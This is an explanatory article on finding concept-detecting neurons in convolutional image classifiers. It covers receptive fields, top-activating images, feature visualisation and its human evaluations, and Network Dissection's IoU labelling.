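# Finding the neurons behind learned concepts in shallow and deep convolutional networks

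## What is a neuron in a convolutional network, and when does it carry a concept?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, applied mostly to images, that slides small grids of numbers across a picture and combines the results over many layers. An image classifier of this kind outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. Training sets the numbers in the grids by adjusting them a little at a time, over a million or more labelled photographs, until the right label usually gets the highest score.

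Those labels name whole pictures ("bedroom" or "Siberian husky") and don't specify what the intermediate layers should compute. Yet researchers who examine trained classifiers keep finding single components that respond to snow, wheels or the heads of dogs, often when no label mentioned them. They call these components neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. To look for "the snow neuron", researchers first need to establish what counts as one neuron and what would make that description true.

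### One image through the network

Simonyan and Zisserman introduced VGG-16, the plainest of the well-known classifiers, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer holds 64 filters. A filter has a 3×3 grid of weights for each input channel, so a filter in this layer has 27 weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. Applying a filter across the image in this way is called convolution. The result is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the weights.

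A nonlinearity follows. VGG-16 has the usual one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces every negative sum with zero. For filter k at position p, the whole step is

$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{q} w_k(c,q)\, h_c(p+q)\Big)$$

where h holds the incoming values, c runs over the incoming channels, q runs over the nine cells of the window, w are the weights and b is the constant. The grid of values that one filter produces is its activation map. The next layer takes all 64 maps as its input, so each of its filters has 3×3×64 = 576 weights and can respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. Without the ReLU there would be little point in stacking layers, because a chain of purely linear steps collapses into one linear step.

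VGG-16 also shrinks the maps at five places by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block. The width of the maps falls from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512.

Each value deep in the network therefore depends on a wide area of the original image, called its receptive field. Two stacked 3×3 layers give a 5×5 receptive field and three give 7×7, and after every pooling step the field grows twice as fast. By the last of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers, it is 196 pixels wide, which is most of the picture. These calculated sizes are upper limits. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the actual receptive fields in AlexNet, an older and smaller network. They covered 11×11-pixel patches of an image in about 5,000 different places and recorded how much each neuron's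 activation changed. In the last pooling layer, the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide. The measured one averaged 72 pixels in the network trained on scenes and 70 in the one trained on objects, little more than a third of the theoretical width.

After the last pooling step, VGG-16 passes its 7×7×512 values to three fully connected layers. Each element in these layers has a weight for every incoming value, and the elements are no longer arranged by position. The last layer produces 1,000 raw scores, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a class can therefore rise because its own score went up or because other classes' scores went down. For example, a neuron might make "ski resort" more probable just by lowering the score of "igloo". For this reason,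 *Feature Visualization* (2017) treats the raw scores as the evidence for each class.

### One channel, one neuron

A single filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces a map of 14×14 = 196 values, and usage differs on whether that map is 196 neurons or one. *Feature Visualization* reserves "neuron" for the value at one position and calls the whole map a channel. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced AlexNet, likewise counts every position and reports hundreds of thousands of neurons. Counting channels instead gives 1,376 across AlexNet's five convolutional layers.

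Researchers who look for concepts mostly treat each channel as one neuron, because all positions in a channel's map share the same weights. A filter that responds to a wheel in the top left corner will respond to the same wheel in the bottom right, so labelling the 196 positions separately would repeat the same label 196 times. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) accordingly take the filter as the basic unit of computation. Many papers use the word "unit" instead of "neuron", and the two mean the same thing here. A fully connected layer has no positions, so each element is a neuron by itself.

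Treating a feature map as one neuron requires choosing how to reduce its activations to one number. The maximum indicates whether the pattern appears anywhere in the image. The average also depends on how much of the image the pattern fills, so a distant snowy peak and a field of snow could have similar maximums but very different averages.

### Two meanings of depth

"Deep" can describe either a layer that comes late in its network or a network that has many layers, and findings about layer position do not carry over to network depth. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet is its last, and a value there depends on a window up to 163 pixels wide. The fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16 has eight more after it, and its window is 24 pixels wide. Comparing the two as "layer five" would be close to meaningless, so most comparisons between networks use the last convolutional layer of each.

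Adding layers does more than widen the receptive field. Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in a 13-layer network with one 5×5 layer, which has the same receptive field. The shallower network's top-1 error (the share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong) was 7% higher.

Most of the evidence on concept neurons comes from five families of network. AlexNet and VGG-16 are simple stacks of layers. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which runs filters of several sizes side by side in each module. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, and *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet.

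| Network | Year | Layers with weights | Neurons in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 256 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 512 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 22 | 1,024 |
| ResNet | 2015 | 18 to 152 | 512 (18 and 34 layers); 2,048 (50, 101 and 152 layers) |
| DenseNet | 2016 | 121 to 264 | 1,024 (121 layers); 2,208 (161 layers) |

The layer counts depend partly on convention. Szegedy and colleagues count 22 layers in GoogLeNet if only those with adjustable weights are included, 27 with pooling layers, and about 100 if every building block counts. As the last column shows, the newer networks are also wider at the end, so width as well as depth could explain differences in the concepts found. A network with 2,048 final neurons has eight times as many places for a concept to appear as AlexNet.

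ResNet and DenseNet also make it less clear what counts as the last layer. He and colleagues had found that stacking more layers can make a network less accurate. A plain 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one, and it did worse even on its training images. They introduced shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output, channel by channel, and the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. As a result, a channel at the end of a ResNet stage holds a running sum of what several blocks contributed. DenseNet keeps these contributions in separate channels. By the settings in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.densenet*, the last convolution of the 161-layer version produces only 48 of the 2,208 channels that reach the classifier, and the rest come from earlier layers.

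GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet average each final feature map to one number and apply a single layer of weights to the averages, so each final convolutional neuron has exactly one weight for each class. VGG-16 has two layers of 4,096 neurons between its final feature maps and the class outputs.

### Objects and scenes

Most of these networks learned from one of two image collections, ImageNet or Places. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, nearly all of them objects and animals. Some classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Places consists of scenes such as bedrooms, airfields and art galleries. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes its two common subsets, Places205, with 2.4 million images in 205 classes, and Places365, with 1.6 million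 in 365.

How surprising a neuron is depends on the labels used to train the network. In a network trained on ImageNet, a neuron that responds to dogs is close to what the labels require. A scene classifier has no labels for beds or lamps, so if one of its neurons responds to beds, the network learned to detect them in the course of learning to recognise bedrooms.

### From the cat's cortex to the scene classifier

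Neuroscientists were asking what single neurons respond to before convolutional networks existed. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats simple patterns and recorded from individual cells in the visual cortex. Each cell responded only to a small region of the visual field. What they called simple cells responded best to a straight edge at a particular angle and position, while complex cells tolerated shifts in the edge's position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that simple cells feed into complex cells. Kunihiko Fukushima built that idea into the neocognitron, a 1980 artificial network that alternated layers of shared filters with layers that shrink the map. The convolution and pooling layers of modern classifiers follow the same plan.

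The same experiment works on an artificial network. Researchers show it many images, record one neuron, and look for what the images that produce the strongest responses have in common. An artificial network also makes it possible to record every neuron at once and switch any of them off.

Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment in 2014 on two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places205 scenes. They showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the 60 images that activated each neuron most strongly, cropped to the region it responded to. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. For about 60% of the neurons in each layer, more than 75% of the images fit the theme. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 neurons detected objects, though the network was trained without object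 labels. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp.

The number of neurons for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the most informative clue. Usefulness for the task therefore seems to explain which objects the neurons detect better than frequency does. The other 115 neurons did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether they reflect incomplete learning or a code made of textures and parts.

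### Three things "the wheel neuron" can mean

Someone who calls a neuron "the wheel neuron" may mean that it responds to wheels, that it responds only to wheels, or that the network cannot recognise things with wheels without it. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

A hypothetical example is neuron 87 in the last convolutional layer of a classifier that has "bicycle" among its classes. The 50 images that activate it most all show spoked wheels. An experimenter then tests it on 10,000 new photographs, 100 of which contain a wheel. Its activation passes a set threshold on 95 of those 100, so it clearly responds to wheels.

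Now the experimenter forces its output to zero and runs the bicycle photographs again. Accuracy was 90% and stays at 90%. Four other neurons also respond to wheels, and frames and handlebars give the bicycle away in any case. The network does not need neuron 87. (Silencing all five wheel neurons together might well do damage, which would show reliance on the group and still not on this member of it.)

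Neuron 87 also passes the threshold on 396 (4%) of the 9,900 photographs without a wheel. Most of these show wall clocks, dartboards or sliced oranges. Since only 95 photographs with a wheel pass the threshold, about four in five of the photographs that activate the neuron contain no wheel. The top 50 images did not show this because clocks activate the neuron slightly less strongly than wheels do.

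Like the evidence for neuron 87, the Mechanical Turk labels show what a neuron's strongest responses have in common. A neuron could get a clear label from 60 images and still respond moderately to many other things. Zhou and colleagues separately tested what the network relies on by removing labelled objects from a photograph one by one for as long as the classification stayed the same. In 87% of bedrooms, the bed was still there at the end. This links the prediction to the bed in the picture, but it does not identify any particular neuron as the one that matters.

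To learn what a neuron contributes, one has to intervene on it. Bau and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on trees, which might only correlate with trees or might help the network process them. They test such neurons by ablation, forcing a neuron's output to zero while leaving everything else alone.

Exclusive response is the hardest of the claims to establish, because it covers every image the experimenter did not try. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents seven lines of evidence that certain early neurons in GoogLeNet detect curves. Some use methods from visual neuroscience, such as rotating an image until one neuron stops responding and the neuron for the next orientation starts. The paper acknowledges that some other pattern might also activate these neurons, and concludes only that any such pattern must be rare or have a weak effect. Exclusive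 response is clearly false for one polysemantic neuron in a later layer of the same network, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

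## How can people see what a neuron responds to, and can they trust the picture?

To see what a neuron responds to, researchers commonly collect the real photographs that activate it most strongly or generate an artificial image that does so. Both methods show only what produces the neuron's highest responses, so people have to guess how it responds to other images. Several experiments have measured how accurate these guesses are.

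### Top-activating images

To find a neuron's top-activating images, a researcher runs a whole dataset through the trained network, sorts the images by the average or maximum of the neuron's activation map, and looks at the top few.

A photograph usually contains much more than the neuron responds to, so it helps to show where in the image the activation comes from. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) cut the ImageNet training photographs into patches before ranking them, and kept at most one patch per photograph. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) left the photographs whole and added a heatmap to each. They made the heatmaps with RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image to work out which parts the activation depends on.

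However, cropping may not separate things that nearly always appear together. Dogs' eyes appear with dogs' faces, so a researcher may not be able to tell from nine photographs of dogs which of the two a neuron detects. Weaker responses, like those of the hypothetical neuron 87 to clocks, are easier to find because the researcher can look further down the ranking, which covers the whole dataset.

### Feature visualisation

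An artificial image can, in principle, contain an eye without a face. Feature visualisation searches for the image x* that does best on this objective:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, usually averaged over the map if the neuron is convolutional. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

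The search usually starts from random noise. The network's weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out the weight adjustments in training, also gives the gradient for the pixels: how much the objective would rise or fall if each one became slightly brighter. Every step moves all the pixels a little in the direction that helps,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

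where η is the step size. This is gradient ascent. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, it finds only a local maximum, so a very different image might activate the neuron even more.

Without a penalty, the method produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* connects this noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to fool a classifier. Pooling seems to cause part of this noise, as do convolutions that skip positions, because both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

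Much of the research on feature visualisation tries to suppress that noise with techniques called regularisers. A total-variation penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, but both methods also weaken real edges. Jitter randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, and many programs also rotate or rescale it. This makes the search less likely to settle on a pattern that activates the neuron only in one exact alignment. The standard method, from *Feature Visualization*, also represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and rescales them so that the fine ones don't dominate the search. Many of these techniques are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to picture the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network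 that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

A stronger option is to search only among images that a generative network can produce. The results can look almost like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details came from the neuron and which from the generator. A generator trained on photographs also tends to put a face around an eye, which brings back the problem that feature visualisation was supposed to solve.

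### Several pictures for one neuron

Gradient ascent normally gives one picture per neuron, and one picture can mislead. For a neuron in the middle of GoogLeNet, it produced eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images together and added a diversity term to the objective:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert \,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

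G_a is a table of how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places in image a. The fraction is the similarity between two images' tables, so the diversity term rewards images that differ. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they still had the texture of fur. The top-activating photographs were consistent with this, and even included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. However, rewarding difference can add details that have nothing to do with the neuron.

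Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, got their variety from the starting point instead. A "grocery store" neuron has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront, and they suspected that a search from noise would mix the two. Their procedure, which they ran on a close variant of AlexNet, has five steps:

1. Collect images that activate the neuron. For a hidden neuron, these were the top 1,000 of 50,000 validation images. For a class neuron, they were the roughly 1,300 training images of that class.
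2. Record a layer's activity for each image (4,096 numbers in a fully connected layer) and compress it to a point on a flat map, so that similar images lie close together.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the pixels of the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run gradient ascent from each of these blurry averages.

The "bell pepper" neuron produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, and the "movie theater" neuron produced pictures of rows of seats and of the front of the building at night. The starting image influences the search but doesn't fully determine the result. When Nguyen and colleagues started from stuffed peppers, they got whole ones. The neuron may not respond to the stuffing, or the search may tend towards whole peppers because they are so common in the training data. Failing to get a picture of something is therefore weak evidence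 that the neuron doesn't respond to it.

Nguyen and colleagues' strangest case was a neuron in fc6, the first fully connected layer, whose picture looked like a scuba diver blended with a turtle. The 15 photographs that activated it most included divers and turtles, but also whales and sharks, so they suggested that "something underwater" might describe it best. They offered two explanations, which could both be true. The clusters may have mixed divers with turtles, so that the starting images did too. Or the neuron may really respond to the mixture, because later layers use it to recognise many classes. They tried two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels responsible, but neither settled the question.

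The diver and the turtle have water in common. But for the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to both cats and cars, the diversity term produced cats, foxes and car bodies, which are hard to cover with a single description.

### Can people predict which photograph activates the neuron?

A picture can look clear without helping people much to understand the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, built a two-choice task to measure this. In its main version, participants see nine reference images that activate a GoogLeNet neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then pick which of two new photographs activates the neuron strongly, where one photograph comes from the top of the neuron's range and the other from the bottom. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.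 The reference images are either real photographs or pictures made with the standard method.

In one experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance with no references. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. In a repeat with 23 people, the scores were 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored 73% and 64%. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons that researchers had hand-picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

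Natural reference images may have an unfair advantage because the test images are also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that the goal is to explain how neurons respond to natural images, which seems right for a classifier of photographs. A more serious limit is that the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's response. Borowski and colleagues designed the task this way to get the best performance possible, so the scores provide little evidence of how well people would separate a strong response from a moderate one.

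The weakly activating references cause another problem, because participants can use them to work out what the neuron does not respond to and choose by elimination. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another). So chance is not really 50% in this task, which also complicates a later comparison of nine networks that used it. Elimination can't explain the whole lead of natural images, because they stayed ahead when participants saw only strongly activating references.

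### Can people predict the effect of covering part of an image?

A defender of feature visualisation could say that the two-choice task tests the wrong thing. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimised images separate what causes a neuron's response from what merely accompanies it. If so, they should help people predict how the response changes when someone alters the image.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 online workers. They took photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet neuron and made two copies of each. In one copy they placed a 90-by-90-pixel square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more.

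People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, probably because they could guess that the main object mattered. Accuracy rose to about 67% with synthetic images, and was within a point or so of that with natural photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Simple rules that use no reference images did almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63%, and so does choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and beat the online workers by only one to six percentage points.

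The test was hard, partly because of its design. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what the neuron responds to, and in many trials the two copies activated the neuron almost equally. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two activations differed more. These problems probably lowered all the scores, but they don't explain why synthetic pictures, which should have had the advantage here, helped no more than ordinary photographs.

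### Can a picture be unrelated to what the neuron does?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualisations can mislead by building networks that produce wrong ones. One of their methods adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet, with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from feature visualisations in progress. The two are easy to tell apart, since a visualisation starts as noise and never looks like a photograph, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. If the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the activation of, say, the "feather" neuron. Otherwise it passes on the activation of a neuron that responds to doughnuts. Gradient ascent therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, even though the circuit's output responds to feathers when the input is a real photograph.

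Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer, so that each neuron had another neuron's picture. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the picture anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's top-1 accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method needs no classifier. In one layer of ResNet-50, they gave every neuron an extra filter with a constant so negative that the ReLU sets its output to zero on natural images. Feature visualisations usually activate a neuron much more strongly than natural images do, which switches on the extra filter, and the filter then controls the picture. All 512 neurons in the layer then produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

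These tricks require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter most to an outside auditor inspecting someone else's model. For everyone else, a result from an unaltered GoogLeNet is more worrying. Geirhos and colleagues fed the pictures generated for its output classes back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those of real photographs of the same class. They used a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The pictures scored around 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A generated "cat" therefore activates the cat neuron through largely different processing than a photograph of a cat does.

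Some of that difference is harmless, since generated images have odd colours and textures that should activate the early layers differently. It is more of a problem in the middle layers, where neurons respond to parts of objects. The check covered only pictures of output neurons, so the results for hidden neurons might be better or worse.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what such pictures can guarantee. Suppose someone knows exactly which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. If the values are 10 and 0, a person who always guesses 5 for a new image will never be wrong by more than 5. The theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no cleverer rule can promise to do better. For any rule that turns the pictures into a prediction f̂, there is a network function f with those same pictures for which

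$$\sup_x \,\lvert f(x) - \hat f(x)\rvert \;\geq\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the largest error over all possible images. The proof works because two functions can share their highest and lowest points and differ everywhere in between, and one can't tell from the pictures which function one has. There is also no rule that can guarantee to predict whether a new image will fall in the upper or lower half of the range. Knowing that the function is monotonic or convex doesn't help. Guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable, although for a function that provably changes slowly, one can at least tell the upper half from the lower.

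This worst-case result doesn't imply that pictures of real neurons are usually misleading, and the participants who scored 82% with synthetic references clearly learned something from them. The same logic counts against judging a neuron from its nine top photographs, which are also extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always together with other methods such as real images. They add that even this combination may fail, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate the top-activating photographs too.

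### Newer methods for deeper networks

The standard method works tolerably on GoogLeNet and VGG but often produces unreadable patterns for later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the images the method generates for a vision transformer have much more fine detail than natural photographs, but they did not see this with VGG.

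Their alternative, MACO, also treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes r at their average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet and adjusts only the phases φ, building the image by the inverse Fourier transform:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

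The image can no longer fill up with fine noise, so the penalty term is dropped. The only other regularisers are random crops and a little added noise.

Fel and colleagues gave 174 people the covered-square test, using output neurons from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Participants did significantly better with MACO's pictures than with the standard ones, which were not significantly better than no pictures. Because output neurons stand for named classes, the test didn't show whether MACO helps with hidden neurons, where people most need help. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a neuron responds to something unnatural, an image with natural magnitudes might not show it.

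VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, matches the generated image to real ones instead of maximising the neuron's activation. It takes 50 real patches that strongly activate the neuron, records the activations they cause in several layers, and adjusts the generated image until its activations have the same distribution. An image with twenty repeated eyes would produce far more high values than the real patches do, so the method discourages such repetition. Because this matching would also copy background such as grass, VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron.

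Görgün and colleagues gave 42 people the covered-square test for nine hidden neurons of ResNet-50. Participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older method. These scores are much higher than the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for a similar older method on GoogLeNet, probably because the questions were easier. Only the ranking of the methods is therefore informative, and it is tentative because the test covered just nine neurons.

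They also compared how strongly the pictures and the 50 top photographs for each neuron activated 90 hidden neurons. A VITAL picture activated the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen top photograph about 56% of the time. A MACO picture did so only about 26% of the time, even though MACO is supposed to find the image a neuron responds to most. VITAL's weakness is that it copies the statistics of top-activating patches, so its pictures partly reflect whatever those patches happen to have in common. It also needs an extra step for polysemantic neurons. Görgün and colleagues had to cluster the patches first to get separate pictures for a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, an approach similar to the one Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016.

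MACO remains in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to the summed activation of all neurons that contribute to a prediction. Researchers still disagree about how to keep the images natural. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-made constraints may introduce their own biases, and that methods which steer an image generator with text prompts lose information in the translation to words. It proposes another method, EnergyDPS, to avoid both problems.

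Colin and colleagues designed two tests that participants couldn't answer by eliminating options. Participants saw a MACO picture, nine top-activating photographs and their heatmaps. They then either clicked where they expected the response in a new photograph or described what they thought triggered it. The study covered six vision transformers and used directions from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, so its scores don't carry over directly to convolutional networks. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median click scored between 71 and 86, depending on the network. Participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but it had the lowest click score of the six and the least agreement among participants about what they were seeing.

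## Which neurons match a concept that people can name?

Studying pictures takes a person time for every neuron, and the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automates this work using photographs in which annotators have already outlined concepts such as lamps. A program measures how well each neuron's active regions fit the outlines for every concept, and each neuron gets a label and a score. Most later labelling methods extend Network Dissection or try to fix one of its limits.

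### How Network Dissection works

The outlines come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labelled dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most annotations mark individual pixels, but a scene or texture label covers the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". A scene label has 38 examples on average, while a colour has 59,250.

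For each convolutional neuron k, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the cut-off T that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Each neuron gets its own cut-off, because some neurons produce much larger values than others.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotations. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of the neighbouring values.
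4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels form the neuron's active region M.
5. Compare M with the annotated region L of each concept c, by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums cover every image in the dataset that has annotations for the concept's category. The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a concept detector if that IoU is above 0.04. A layer's number of unique detectors is the number of different concepts it detects, and researchers use it to compare layers and networks.

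### A worked example

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels. The neuron is active on 50,000 of these pixels (0.5%). Lamps cover 80,000 pixels, and 20,000 of the active pixels lie on lamps. The union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 110,000, or about 0.18.

That IoU is far above the threshold of 0.04, although 60% of the active region lies outside lamps and three quarters of the lamp area is inactive. An overlap of only 5,000 pixels would reach the threshold, even though 90% of the active region would then lie outside lamps. The threshold is still well above chance. An active region of the same size scattered at random would cover about 400 lamp pixels, giving an IoU of 0.003.

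The fixed cut-off also limits how high a score can go. If a concept covers 1 million pixels (10% of the total), a neuron with 50,000 active pixels can score at most 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.05, even when all of them fall on the concept. In general, the highest possible IoU is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the active region that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
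|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | impossible |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.8% (the lamps) | 0.63 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | impossible |

By this arithmetic, a neuron can qualify as a detector only for concepts that cover between about 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels. The real limits are a little looser, because a neuron may be active on more than 0.5% of the pixels in the images that count for a given category. But the score still depends on the size of the concept as well as the quality of the match, so a neuron that is active only on sky could score lower than an imprecise lamp detector.

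In their longer account of the method, Zhou and colleagues report that raising or lowering the 0.04 threshold changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. The best detectors they found, for buses and airplanes in ResNet and DenseNet, have an IoU above 0.25.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on the AlexNet trained on Places205, because people had already described its neurons in the 2014 Mechanical Turk experiment. In conv5, the last convolutional layer, raters had accepted a human description for 194 of the 256 neurons. New raters saw a phrase and 15 images with a neuron's active regions highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions. They did not know whether a person or the program had written the phrase.

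For conv5, the raters approved 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels. For the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. Zhou and colleagues report that, for conv5, raters approved 86% of the automatic scene labels and 75% of the object labels, but only 39% of the texture labels. Some of the disagreement was about wording. The program labelled one neuron "crosswalk", for example, where a person had written "horizontal lines".

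The 71% applies only to neurons in the layer with an accepted human description, since the check left out the 62 without one. The raters saw only strongly activating regions, so they could not tell whether a label also fits a neuron's weaker responses.

### A neuron for airplanes

In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied a revised version of the method to a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They replaced the human outlines with ones from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically, which gave them 1,825 concepts. They also widened the cut-off from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%, so the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

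Neuron 150 in the last convolutional layer matched airplanes best, with an IoU of 9.0%. None of the 365 training labels is "airplane". The closest are five scenes, "airfield", "airport terminal", "hangar", "landing deck" and "runway", and photographs of these places do not always contain an airplane.

Although 9.0% sounds low, the neuron did well when Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which shares no images or classes with Places365. ImageNet has two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They classified an image as showing an airplane if the neuron's highest activation anywhere in it exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, so guessing gives 50%.

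This is good evidence that the neuron responds to airplanes, including in photographs unlike the ones the network learned from. As with the hypothetical neuron 87, it is much weaker evidence that the neuron responds only to airplanes. If the rule was wrong for 14.4% of images with airplanes and 14.4% of images without them, only about one in 85 of the ImageNet photographs that passed it would show an airplane.

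### Neurons that need more than one word

Network Dissection gives each neuron one label, which poorly describes a neuron that responds to several things. Zhou and colleagues found a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The program combines the outlines in the same way and calculates the IoU as before. If the neuron in the worked example had 20,000 active pixels on horses and 20,000 on dogs, and each animal covered 60,000 pixels, "horse" alone would score 0.22 and "horse OR dog" would score 0.31.

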